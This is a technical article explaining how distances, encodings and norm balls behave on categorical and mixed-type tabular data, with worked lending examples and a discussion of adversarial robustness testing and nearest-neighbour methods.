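# Distances and norm balls on categorical and mixed-type tabular data

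## What norm balls and nearest neighbours assume about data

A distance between two items is a number that is small when they are alike and large when they differ. Machine learning uses distances in at least two ways. Nearest-neighbour methods answer a question about a new case using the stored cases closest to it. Robustness tests check whether a model's answer changes anywhere within a small distance of a case it handles correctly. Researchers developed most robustness methods on images, but much of the data behind lending, medical and network-security decisions is in tables, where distances are harder to define.

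### Tables and their features

A table has one record per row and one feature per column. A numerical feature, such as age or income, takes values that one can subtract. An ordinal feature, such as education level, has ordered categories with no fixed gaps between them. A doctorate ranks above a bachelor's degree, but not by a defined number of units. A nominal feature, such as email provider, has categories with no order. Mixed-type data has both numerical and categorical features.

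Every coordinate of an image stands for the colour of a pixel, but in a table one coordinate may hold a salary, the next an age and the next a marital status (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022, *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*). *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020) adds that features span different ranges, that values are often missing, that an attacker cannot alter some features, and that some combinations of values make no sense.

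Take a lender's table with four features, two numerical and two nominal, and three of its records.

| Feature | Possible values | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 90 | 40 | 41 | 75 |
| Yearly income (dollars) | 0 to 200,000 | 50,000 | 52,000 | 150,000 |
| Employment type | 5 categories | salaried | salaried | salaried |
| Email provider | 20 categories | provider P | provider Q | provider P |

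Most people would say that B resembles A more than C does. B is a year older than A, earns slightly more, and uses a different email service. C is 35 years older than A and earns three times as much, but matches A on both nominal features. Any single distance therefore requires a choice of how much a different email provider counts relative to 35 years and 100,000 dollars, and the table doesn't determine that choice.

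### Metrics, norms and balls

A distance is a metric if it is never negative, is zero only between an item and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from x to z directly is never longer than going through y. The items need not be numbers. For example, the Hamming distance, which counts the features on which two records differ, is a metric on any table with no missing values.

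A norm demands more structure. It measures the length of a vector, so the data must consist of vectors that one can add and stretch. Doubling a vector has to double its length, and the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths. The distance between two inputs is then the norm of their difference. A table with nominal features therefore needs some numerical encoding before a norm applies to it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the family of norms that most robustness tests use:

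$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^n |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this adds up the absolute changes, and with p = 2 it gives ordinary straight-line distance. As p goes to infinity it approaches the largest absolute change, which is the l-infinity norm. The l0 "norm" counts how many coordinates changed. It isn't actually a norm, because doubling a change doesn't change the count. A change that moves one coordinate by 3 and another by 4 has l0 size 2, l1 size 7, l2 size 5 and l-infinity size 4.

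The norm ball around an input x contains every point whose distance from x is at most a budget ε. In two dimensions the l1 ball is a diamond, the l2 ball a disc and the l-infinity ball a square. The l0 ball of radius 1 is a cross, made of the two lines through x parallel to the axes.

The choice of norm matters a lot when data has many dimensions. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of l-infinity size 0.1, l2 size 2.8 and l1 size 78.4. Turning a single white pixel black is a change of size 1 under all three norms. An l-infinity test with a budget of 0.1 therefore allows the shift and forbids the black pixel, while an l2 test with a budget of 1 does the opposite.

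All norm balls are convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two points in the ball stays inside it. If a and b both lie within ε of x, the triangle inequality puts every point (1 − t)a + tb, for t between 0 and 1, within (1 − t)ε + tε = ε of x as well. The l0 ball of radius 1 around (0, 0) is not convex, because it contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each differ from (0, 0) in one coordinate, but not their midpoint (0.5, 0.5), which differs in two. Convexity helps with computation because a search that leaves a closed convex set can always return to the single nearest point in the set, measured in l2 distance.

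### Adversarial examples and two ways to find them

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "adversarial example" for any input that an attacker designs to make a model err. Most of the literature uses a narrower definition, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) formalizes as a changed input x′ that the model misclassifies and that lies within distance ε of a natural input x. The narrower definition assumes that a change this small does not alter the true class, so a different answer from the model must be a mistake.

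The choice of distance and budget is part of a threat model. A full threat model states which changes an attacker is assumed able to make, the attacker's goal (any error, or one specific error), and what the attacker knows (the model's internals, or only its outputs). Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Given a threat model, a tester can measure robustness as the worst loss that any allowed change produces, averaged over inputs, or as the average size of the smallest change that causes an error. Both are usually intractable to compute exactly, so testers estimate them by running attacks.

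The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss J with respect to the input, meaning how fast the loss rises as each coordinate rises. Only the signs matter after that, and every coordinate moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

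$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label. If the gradient is (−0.8, 0.3) and ε is 0.1, the first coordinate falls by 0.1 and the second rises by 0.1. When no component of the gradient is zero, the resulting point is a corner of the l-infinity ball. The step reaches a point of highest loss in the ball for logistic regression, but only approximates one for a neural network.

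Goodfellow and colleagues also explain that such a faint change can have a large effect because small changes to many coordinates add up. In a linear model with n coordinates and weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts the output by εmn. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.5, the shift is 39.2 for a 784-pixel image and 0.2 for a four-column table.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size α. After each step the attacker projects the point back onto the allowed region if it has left it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

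$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where S is the set of allowed changes and Π is the projection. For an l-infinity ball, projecting just means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its starting value. Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better, while granting that isolated worse points might exist. PGD has since become the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

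### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbours method, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges introduced in 1951, has almost no training phase beyond storing the labelled records. For a new record, it computes the distance to every stored one, keeps the k closest (k is usually a small whole number), and returns their most common label, or their average value if the task is to predict a number. Analysts also use the distance to the k-th neighbour as an outlier score, because a record with no others nearby is probably unusual.

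A nearest-neighbour classifier fits nothing else, so the choice of distance largely determines the predictions it makes from its stored records. A classical result guarantees that, with two classes and an unlimited supply of stored records, the classifier's error is at most twice the lowest error any classifier could reach. This guarantee gives little help in choosing a distance for a table with a few thousand rows.

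A nearest-neighbour search depends only on the ranking of distances, so multiplying every distance by ten returns the same neighbours. A norm ball depends on the actual distances, because someone has to choose its radius, ε. The search also compares a new record only with stored records, whereas a ball contains points that nobody has observed and that may not correspond to any possible record.

### Why balls suited images

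Carlini and Wagner map all pixel intensities to the same scale, from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.1 means the same thing at every pixel. Any value between two greys is also a grey, though an 8-bit image must round it to one of 256 levels.

Small changes are also hard to see, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave an argument specific to the l-infinity ball. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently if they differ by less than that at every pixel. Their best-known example changes the answer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the image encoding. For handwritten digits they allowed a much larger ε of 0.25, on the grounds that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits easily. With that ε, FGSM raised a simple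 classifier's error rate to 99.9%.

Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric matches human perception exactly. Gilmer and colleagues are more critical and call these norms a poor proxy for what people see. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet for most images it is a large change under any of the norms. Gilmer and colleagues do accept that sufficiently small norm-bounded changes are indistinguishable from the original. So for images, the changes inside a small enough ball are harmless, and the ball's main fault is that it leaves out many other harmless changes.

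Carlini and colleagues call norm balls highly limited but still defend them, reasoning that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. This inference is plausible for images, where any point in the ball is, up to rounding, a picture somebody could submit. It is much weaker for tables, because a model might fail only at points that don't correspond to any possible record.

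*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) compares the effects of one attack, FGSM, on an image and a table row. FGSM changes the predicted label of a photograph of a sleeping koala without altering the image in a way a viewer would notice, but it changes a patient's record in a diabetes table in ways a reader can easily spot. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 53 studies, likewise concludes that norm limits work well for pixels and less well for table columns. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the approach still does not carry over reliably from images to tables.

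### Five assumptions

Drawing a norm ball around a record, or ranking records by distance under a norm, requires several assumptions that pixels satisfy more or less automatically.

Norm balls and nearest neighbours assume that differences within a feature are meaningful. Subtracting A's age from C's gives 35 years, but provider P can't be subtracted from provider Q until someone chooses an encoding, and the result depends on that encoding. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that under one-hot encoding, switching category produces a large, fixed l2 distance. Ordinal features fall in between, because the direction of a difference is meaningful but the step size is arbitrary.

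Norm balls also assume that changes in different features can be measured in a common unit. The l1 and l2 norms combine changes in years, dollars and categories into one total. The l-infinity norm uses only the largest change, but identifying the largest also requires a common unit. Mathov and colleagues think the vastly different scales of tabular features compromise all three norms, which is one reason they prefer to count altered features.

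Using a norm ball also assumes that the points inside it are possible inputs. Silva and colleagues treat a record as invalid if a one-hot column holds anything other than 0 or 1, or if a feature has no active category or more than one. Numerical columns can have rules too. In an example from Dyrmishi and colleagues, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt, so changing only one of the three makes the record invalid. A neighbour search over stored records avoids this problem if those records are valid.

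Points between two inputs should also be meaningful. The midpoint between A and C is meaningful because it is a person aged 57 and a half, but the midpoint between A and B is not, because it is a customer whose email provider is half P and half Q. PGD passes through such points as it follows the gradient of the loss, which Mathov and colleagues call "arbitrary at best" for a nominal feature.

Finally, norm balls and nearest neighbours both assume that distance separates near records from far ones. A neighbour search is useful only if the closest records are clearly closer than the rest, and that gap can shrink as features are added. A norm ball needs a budget that separates small changes from large ones. Kireev and colleagues doubt that such a budget exists for a fraud detector. They ask whether changing a payment from 200 to 201 dollars is imperceptible, and whether switching the device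 from an Android phone to an iPhone is. They would instead limit what the change costs the attacker. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". This alters one feature, the smallest change that l0 can register, but the lender may now be right to refuse the loan.

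## How encodings set the distance between categories

The choice of encoding determines how far apart any two categories are. The easiest way to compare encodings is to write these distances in a table with one row and one column per category. *A general framework for implementing distances for categorical variables* (van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues, 2023) calls this table a category dissimilarity matrix. The distance between two records is then the sum, over all features, of the entries for their categories.

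Their example is a nationality feature with one person each from the Netherlands, Italy and Greece. Italy and Greece are closer to each other geographically, and perhaps culturally, than either is to the Netherlands. The column doesn't contain this information, but any encoding sets a distance between each pair of countries.

### One number per category

The simplest encoding numbers the categories. Suppose the lender's five employment types are retired, salaried, self-employed, student and unemployed, and the software numbers them 1 to 5 in alphabetical order. Students (4) are at distance 1 from unemployed customers (5). If someone renames "unemployed" to "between jobs", that category becomes number 1 and every other code goes up by one. Unemployed customers are now at distance 4 from students, so they have gone from joint nearest to farthest although no customer has changed. Five categories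 can be ordered in 120 ways, which give 60 different distance tables because reversing an order preserves the distances.

In *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, Wilson and Martinez (1997) discuss colours coded from 1 to 6 and conclude that a linear distance on such codes "makes little sense". Integer codes are easier to defend for ordinal features, where only the step sizes are arbitrary.

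Integer codes also mislead attacks that follow gradients. He and colleagues warn that an attack algorithm may treat the numeric gap between two codes as a real difference. The previous section mentioned the view of Mathov and colleagues that a derivative along a nominal feature is arbitrary, and for integer codes a short calculation confirms it. Let f(k) be a model's loss as a function of the code k, and compare it with

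$$g(k) = f(k) + c\,\sin(2\pi k)$$

The sine is zero at every whole number, so f and g agree on every actual category. But their slopes at those points differ by 2πc, which is 0.63 for c = 0.1. FGSM uses only the sign of the slope, so it could move the code up for one model and down for the other, even though both models give the same output for every possible customer. Trained networks usually learn smoother curves than g, but their slopes are still arbitrary if the categories are in an arbitrary order.

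*Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), an early paper on tables, proposed a gradient attack called LowProFool and acknowledged that such methods have limitations on discrete features. Mathov and colleagues point out that the paper's experiments treated categorical features as continuous and dropped nominal ones.

The single number can also come from the data. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, use category frequencies. They study backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data, and they wanted a trigger that could shift every column, including the categorical ones. A category with count c gets the code

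$$r = \frac{c_{\max} - c}{c_{\max} - 1}$$

where c_max is the count of the commonest category. The commonest category therefore gets 0 and the rarest ones get values near 1. Small offsets, in alphabetical order for example, separate categories with equal counts. Say provider P has 400 customers, Q has 390, and R and S have 20 each. P and Q are then 0.025 apart, P and R are 0.95 apart, and R and S are 0.001 apart, because all that matters is how popular each provider is. Tajalli and colleagues report that models trained on these codes match or even beat models trained on standard encodings. So good predictive accuracy isn't evidence that an encoding's distances mean anything.

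Target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome of its training records. If 8% of salaried customers, 10% of self-employed customers and 40% of unemployed customers default on their loans, the codes are 0.08, 0.10 and 0.40. Salaried and self-employed customers are then 0.02 apart, and unemployed customers are at least 0.30 from both. These distances seem much more sensible than those from numbering the categories alphabetically.

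Target encoding gives categories with equal outcome rates the same code. If students and self-employed customers both default at 10%, the distance between them is zero, and a model that uses only this column can't distinguish the two groups. Codes for rare categories are also unreliable. An email provider with two customers, one of whom defaulted, gets a code of 0.50. Analysts often pull such codes towards the overall average, for example by adding 20 imaginary customers who default at the overall rate. If that rate is 12%, the code becomes (1 + 2.4)/22, or about 0.15. Adding 5 or 100 imaginary customers instead would change the distances.

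### One-hot vectors

One-hot encoding avoids imposing an order by giving each category its own column. Salaried might become (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and unemployed (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The difference between any two categories contains one −1, one +1 and otherwise zeros, so every pair is at l1 distance 2, l2 distance √2 (about 1.41) and l-infinity distance 1.

If m features change category at once, the difference contains m entries of −1 and m of +1. The l1 distance is then 2m and the l2 distance is √(2m), but the l-infinity distance is still 1. Setting each distance to be at most ε gives the number of whole category changes that a ball admits, provided that no numerical feature moves:

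- An l1 ball admits up to ε/2 changes, rounded down.
- An l2 ball admits up to ε²/2 changes, rounded down.
- An l-infinity ball admits no changes if ε is below 1, and otherwise admits any number of them.

| Budget ε | Changes in the l1 ball | Changes in the l2 ball | Changes in the l-infinity ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | all |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | all |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | all |
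| 3 | 1 | 4 | all |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | all |

The l-infinity ball is the most awkward of the three. Take a table with ten nominal features of ten categories each, which has 10 billion possible one-hot encoded records. The ball around a record contains only that record when ε is below 1, and all 10 billion when ε is 1 or more. Budgets borrowed from images, such as 0.1 or 0.25, are below 1, so a tester who uses one of them never tries switching a category. These smaller balls do contain points with fractional one-hot values, but those points are not records.

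The l2 ball grows in steps. At ε = 1.5, it contains the original record and the 90 records that differ from it in one feature. At ε = 2, it also contains the 3,645 records that differ in two features. Every ε from √2 up to but not including 2 allows the same category changes.

*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* notes that numerical changes can often fool a model within a much smaller l2 budget than a category switch requires. An attack algorithm with a single budget must therefore either severely restrict category changes or allow disproportionately large changes overall. For example, if numerical columns run from 0 to 1, a budget of √2 allows one category switch but also allows any one number to move across its entire range.

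On a purely nominal table with one-hot encoding, the l1 distance between two rows is twice the Hamming distance, which counts the features on which they differ. The l2 distance is the square root of twice the Hamming distance. All three distances therefore give the same nearest neighbours. Argiento, Filippi-Mazzola and Paci (2022), in *Model-based clustering of categorical data based on the Hamming distance*, note that with p features the Hamming distance can take only whole-number values from 0 to p. Ties are therefore common.

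The equal spacing is also easy to break by accident. Statisticians often drop one of the columns because the remaining ones determine it, and an ordinary linear regression with an intercept makes the same predictions either way. But if they drop the column for unemployed, that category becomes a row of zeros, at l1 distance 1 from every other employment type, while the others remain 2 apart. An l1 ball with ε = 1 then includes changes into or out of unemployment but no other change of employment type. Similarly, changing a yes/no feature produces an l1 distance of 1 if the feature is stored in one column and 2 if it is stored in two.

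### Learned embeddings

An embedding gives each category a short vector that a neural network learns during training. Categories that play similar roles in the training task tend to get similar vectors. The distance between two categories is the distance between their vectors, so it can vary from pair to pair without anyone setting each distance by hand.

Mathov and colleagues embed the whole record. Their attack searches for a changed record that fools the model while staying close to the original in l2 distance in the embedded space. It separately limits the size of the change in the original table. They argue that a good embedding captures the meaning of nominal features and the interactions between features, and so guides the attack towards consistent records.

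Nandy and Chauhan (2023), in *Non-Uniform Adversarial Perturbations for Discrete Tabular Datasets*, argue that distance between records in a discrete table is not well defined, so they define it through embeddings of the features. Because some features matter more than others, their attack has to choose which set of features to change. Searching over sets is slow, so they replace the problem with a continuous one and solve it with an approximate form of gradient descent. They demonstrate this Discrete Non-uniform Approximation (DNA) attack on two large e-commerce datasets in which one of two classes heavily dominates. A successful attack of this kind is much stronger evidence that the models are fragile than that the learned distance is a good measure of similarity.

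The main problem with embedding distances is that a model's predictions don't determine them. For example, a network might place three employment types at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second type is nearest to the first, at distance 1. If we multiply the first coordinate of every vector by 3 and divide the weights applied to that coordinate by 3, the network's outputs stay the same. But the second type is now at distance 3 from the first, so the third type, at distance 2, is the nearest. In practice, training favours some scalings over others, but for reasons unrelated to similarity between categories.

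This matters most when the distance comes from the model under test. Each model then has its own distance, so a budget of 0.5 for one isn't comparable to a budget of 0.5 for another, and retraining a model also changes the test. A fixed embedding, trained separately and shared by all the models under comparison, would avoid this, though its distances would still reflect the task it was trained on. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) also uses embeddings, but as part of a defence against attackers with limited money.

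### Distances from category frequencies

Statisticians have long computed distances between categories directly from data, without a neural network. The baseline is simple matching, also called the overlap measure, which assigns 0 to a match and 1 to a mismatch. Summing these values over features gives the Hamming distance.

Simple matching ignores how common each category is. *Similarity Measures for Categorical Data* (Chandola, Boriah and Kumar, 2007) illustrates this with a set of 25 blue squares, 25 blue circles, two green squares and one green circle. Under simple matching, a blue square is as similar to a blue circle as a green square is to a green circle, although sharing a rare colour might be stronger evidence of similarity than sharing a common one.

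Goodall's measure, from 1966, treats all mismatches alike but counts a match on a rare value as closer than a match on a common value. In the Goodall3 variant, two records that share a category with relative frequency p are p² apart on that feature. If 60% of the lender's customers use provider P, two of them are 0.36 apart on email provider, while two customers of a provider with a 1% share are 0.0001 apart. As van de Velden and colleagues point out, a category then has a non-zero distance from itself, which violates the usual requirements for a distance. For example, a ball of radius 0.3 around a customer of provider P wouldn't contain that customer.

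Other measures leave matches at zero and weight mismatches by how common the two categories are. Occurrence frequency (OF) multiplies the logarithms of the categories' inverse relative frequencies, and inverse occurrence frequency (IOF) multiplies the logarithms of their counts. If 1,000 customers include 500 at provider P, 300 at Q, and 10 each at R and S, OF puts the rare providers R and S farther apart than the common providers P and Q, while IOF does the reverse.

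| Measure | Distance between x and y | P to Q (both common) | R to S (both rare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IOF | ln(count of x) × ln(count of y) | 35.4 | 5.3 |
| OF | ln(1,000 / count of x) × ln(1,000 / count of y) | 0.8 | 21.2 |

IOF puts the two common providers farther apart than the two rare ones, and OF does the reverse. Neither is a metric. Under OF, the distance from R to S by way of P is 6.4, less than a third of the direct distance. IOF also puts a provider with a single customer at distance zero from every other provider, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

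The Eskin measure sets the distance for every mismatch to 2/q², where q is the number of categories in the feature. A different employment type (q = 5) then adds 0.08, and a different email provider (q = 20) adds 0.005.

Chandola and colleagues compared 14 such measures by using them to find outliers in 23 datasets. In each dataset they treated one class as the outliers and mixed equal numbers of outliers and normal records into a test set. They scored each test record in two ways, both based on its neighbours in a sample of normal records. One was the distance to the tenth-nearest neighbour, and the other was the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded a record's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' are. Accuracy was the share of true outliers among the top-ranked half of the test set, so a random ranking should score about 0.5. A conference version of the study followed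 in 2008.

| Measure | Average accuracy, distance to tenth neighbour | Average accuracy, local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|
| Lin (based on information theory) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| OF | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Simple matching | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Goodall3 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| IOF | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Eskin | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Chandola and colleagues concluded that no measure is always best. The averages support this, since Goodall3 ties with simple matching under one method and shares first place among all 14 measures under the other. The gaps are far larger on individual datasets. With tenth-neighbour scoring, OF scored 0.48 to simple matching's 0.03 on one dataset, but 0.28 to its 1.00 on another. The study also converted all numerical features to categories and used one measure for every feature in a table, so the results provide little evidence about mixed-type data.

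### The value difference metric

Stanfill and Waltz proposed the value difference metric (VDM) in 1986. It uses the labels of the training records and treats two categories as close if they go with similar outcomes. Wilson and Martinez give a simplified form, without the feature weights of the original:

$$\mathrm{vdm}(x, y) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left| P(c \mid x) - P(c \mid y) \right|^q$$

Here C is the number of classes, and P(c | x) is the share of training records with category x that belong to class c. The exponent q, which is not a number of categories here, is usually 1 or 2. In the paper's example, the task is to recognize apples, and red is closer to green than to blue because red and green things are both fairly often apples.

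The lender has two classes, default and repay. With q = 1, the distance between salaried and self-employed is |0.08 − 0.10| + |0.92 − 0.90| = 0.04. Between salaried and unemployed it is |0.08 − 0.40| + |0.92 − 0.60| = 0.64, which is 16 times as large. One-hot encoding makes the two distances equal.

With two classes and q = 1, VDM is twice the distance under target encoding, so it has the same weaknesses. Students and self-employed customers are still at distance 0 if they default at the same rate, and distances involving rare categories are still unreliable. For example, two email providers with one customer each are at the maximum distance of 2 if one customer defaulted and the other repaid, and at distance 0 if both repaid.

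Setting the exponent q to 2 changes the two distances to 0.0008 and 0.2048, a ratio of 256. The triangle inequality also fails, because going from salaried to unemployed through self-employed adds up to only 0.1808, less than the direct distance of 0.2048.

Categories that never occur in the training data need a convention, since their outcome shares are 0/0. Wilson and Martinez set the shares to 0 for every class and mention 1/C as an alternative. With q = 1, setting them to 0 puts a new employment type at distance 1 from every known type, because the known type's shares sum to 1. Using 1/C gives the new type a 50% default rate, which places it 0.84 from salaried but only 0.20 from unemployed. The lender's system would then treat an unfamiliar job category much like unemployment.

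### Are equal distances neutral?

Some of these results are odd, and there is a good argument for using one-hot encoding instead, which treats all categories as equally far apart. Equal spacing is the only choice that uses no information about individual categories. If the distances shouldn't depend on what the categories are called, then shuffling the names must leave the table of distances unchanged. Some shuffle takes any given pair of categories to any other pair, so all the distances have to be equal.

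Putting every pair of categories at the same distance treats all category names alike, but the distances still depend on how someone divided people into categories. If the lender splits "salaried" into "salaried, public sector" and "salaried, private sector", two customers who used to match on employment can become as far apart on it as a salaried customer and an unemployed one. Merging two categories removes the distance between them.

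Equal spacing also implies that all pairs of different categories are equally dissimilar, even when people know that some are more alike. In the nationality example, it implies that Greece is no more like Italy than the Netherlands is. Ienco, Pensa and Meo (2015) call it a strong limitation that overlap measures can't capture similarities that human experts clearly identify, and they learn distances from the data instead.

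Wilson and Martinez note that no distance function generalizes better than any other when averaged over every possible prediction problem with equal weight. That includes equal spacing, so the result gives no reason to prefer it. They add that real problems aren't an even sample of all possible ones, so some distances can still do better in practice. Equal spacing seems a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing about the categories, and anyone can reproduce it, but it's hard to defend for a feature like employment type.

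### Building the answer into the distance

A different objection to VDM and target encoding is that they define similarity in terms of the prediction task. This is mostly harmless for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The aim is to predict the label, so it makes sense to treat records as similar when they tend to have the same label, as long as the analyst computes the rates from training data alone. Van de Velden and colleagues find that distances that use the association with the outcome can improve such classifiers.

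The objection is much more serious for robustness tests. Suppose customers of email provider P default 5% of the time and customers of provider Q 30% of the time. The VDM distance between the providers is 0.5, so a ball with a budget of 0.1 excludes a switch from Q to P. But opening a new email account is free, and a dishonest applicant would try switching to the provider with the better record. The test would therefore miss a model that approves anyone with an address at P.

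The same budget excludes a change from salaried to unemployed, and here the exclusion is sensible because losing a job affects whether someone can repay. VDM can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the difference in default rates between categories, and email providers can differ in default rates without influencing repayment. Distinguishing them requires knowing what causes default, which the labels don't provide.

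Label-based distances also change when the outcomes change. If the default rate of self-employed customers rises from 10% to 14%, their distance from salaried customers triples from 0.04 to 0.12. A switch between the two categories used to fit within the budget of 0.1 and now exceeds it, although neither the customers' options nor the model has changed.

One way to avoid labels is to compare categories by the other features they occur with. If 70% of provider P's customers are salaried and 10% unemployed, provider Q has almost the same mix, and provider R's customers are mostly unemployed, then P is close to Q and far from R. Van de Velden and colleagues describe a family of these association-based distances, which depend on correlations in the table instead of on the label. The email example could still go wrong in much the same way, because switching from R to P is free for the applicant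 but counts as a large change.

Van de Velden and colleagues leave open how to tell whether a chosen distance is appropriate. An analyst choosing a distance for a classifier can partly check the choice by comparing accuracy on held-out records. Robustness tests have no equivalent check, because the distance determines which changes in the model's predictions count as failures.

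## Combining features measured on different scales

Once the lender has chosen the distances between email providers, it still has to combine them with differences in years and dollars. The usual method is to rescale every feature and then apply one norm to the rescaled values. The scaling can determine whether B or C is A's nearest neighbour.

### Scaling as an exchange rate

Min-max scaling subtracts a feature's smallest value and divides by its range, so all values lie between 0 and 1. Standardization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Robust scaling subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The subtracted amount cancels out when we compare two records, so only the divisor affects distances.

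The divisors for two features determine how large a difference in one counts as much as a given difference in the other. Suppose the lender's customers span the full ranges of age and income. Their ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and an interquartile range of 24 years, and their incomes have a standard deviation of 30,000 dollars and an interquartile range of 40,000 dollars.

| Scaling | Divisor for age | Divisor for income | One year counts as much as |
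|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 72 years | $200,000 | $2,778 |
| Standardization | 15 years | $30,000 | $2,000 |
| Robust | 24 years | $40,000 | $1,667 |

These rates depend only on which customers are in the table, not on any judgement about how age compares with income in lending.

A single customer can change some scaling factors a lot. Suppose average income is 60,000 dollars and one of the lender's 1,000 customers earns 10 million. The range of income grows by a factor of 50, so the min-max difference between A and C falls from 0.5 to 0.01, and income has almost no effect on the search for neighbours. A norm ball with a budget of 0.1 used to allow a change of 20,000 dollars, and now it allows a change of a million. The standard deviation rises too, about tenfold to 316,000 dollars, while the interquartile range barely changes.

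Robust scaling can fail on features that are mostly constant. If 80% of customers have no investment income, the interquartile range of that feature is zero, so the scaling is undefined.

### Distances from A to B and C

With min-max scaling, one-hot columns and the l2 norm, the two distances are

$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{1}{72}\right)^2+0.01^2+2}\approx 1.41, \qquad d(A,C)=\sqrt{\left(\tfrac{35}{72}\right)^2+0.5^2}\approx 0.70$$

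The 2 in the first formula comes from the change of email provider. This change therefore counts as twice the difference between A and C, who differ in age by 35 years and in income by a factor of three. It counts as much as the difference between an 18-year-old with no income and a 90-year-old earning 200,000 dollars, who are also √2 apart.

If the lender standardizes age and income but leaves the one-hot columns at 0 and 1, A to B is 1.42 and A to C is 4.07, so B is now the nearest. If it standardizes the one-hot columns too, the answer depends on how popular the providers are. A column that holds 1 for a share p of customers has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), which is small when the category is rare, and dividing by a small number gives a large result. The l2 distance between categories with shares p and r becomes

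$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{p(1-p)}+\frac{1}{r(1-r)}}$$

This is about 3.3 for shares of 0.3 and 0.2, and about 10.2 for shares of 0.5 and 0.01.

| Scaling (l2 norm) | A to B | A to C | Nearest to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, plain one-hot | 1.41 | 0.70 | C |
| Standardized numbers, plain one-hot | 1.42 | 4.07 | B |
| Everything standardized, P 30%, Q 20% | 3.3 | 4.07 | B |
| Everything standardized, P 50%, Q 1% | 10.2 | 4.07 | C |

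In the last row, the distance for a customer's switch to a little-known email service is the same as for an income rise of ten standard deviations, or 300,000 dollars. It might be reasonable to add some distance for a rare category, but it's hard to see why it should be that much.

### Gower's distance

Statisticians have had a standard distance for mixed-type data since Gower (1971), in *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*, proposed a coefficient that scores each feature separately and averages the scores. As the documentation of a software package explains in gower-metric's *Metric Description*, the average covers only the features on which a comparison is possible. Written as a distance, it is

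$$d(i,j)=\frac{\sum_k \delta_{ijk}\,d_{ijk}}{\sum_k \delta_{ijk}}$$

where δ is 1 if records i and j can be compared on feature k and 0 otherwise. For a numerical feature, d is the absolute difference divided by the range. For a nominal feature, d is the simple matching distance, 0 or 1. Analysts can also give the features unequal weights, but *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), which uses Gower's distance to measure how far language models move a record when asked to change its predicted outcome, notes that the weights are typically 1.

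Skipping missing values can break the triangle inequality. For example, with two yes/no features, the record (unknown, yes) is at distance 0 from both (yes, yes) and (no, yes), but those two records are 0.5 apart.

For the lender's records, the distance from A to B is (0.014 + 0.010 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.256, and the distance from A to C is (0.486 + 0.500 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.247. C is still slightly nearer to A, but B would be nearer if C were 78 instead of 75.

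Categorical features influence Gower's distance more than numerical features do, even though every feature's score runs from 0 to 1. Wang, Yabes and Chang (2019), in *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables*, explain that a categorical difference is always 0 or 1, whereas numerical differences mostly fall in between. We can measure this imbalance by calculating how far apart two randomly chosen records are, on average, on each type of feature.

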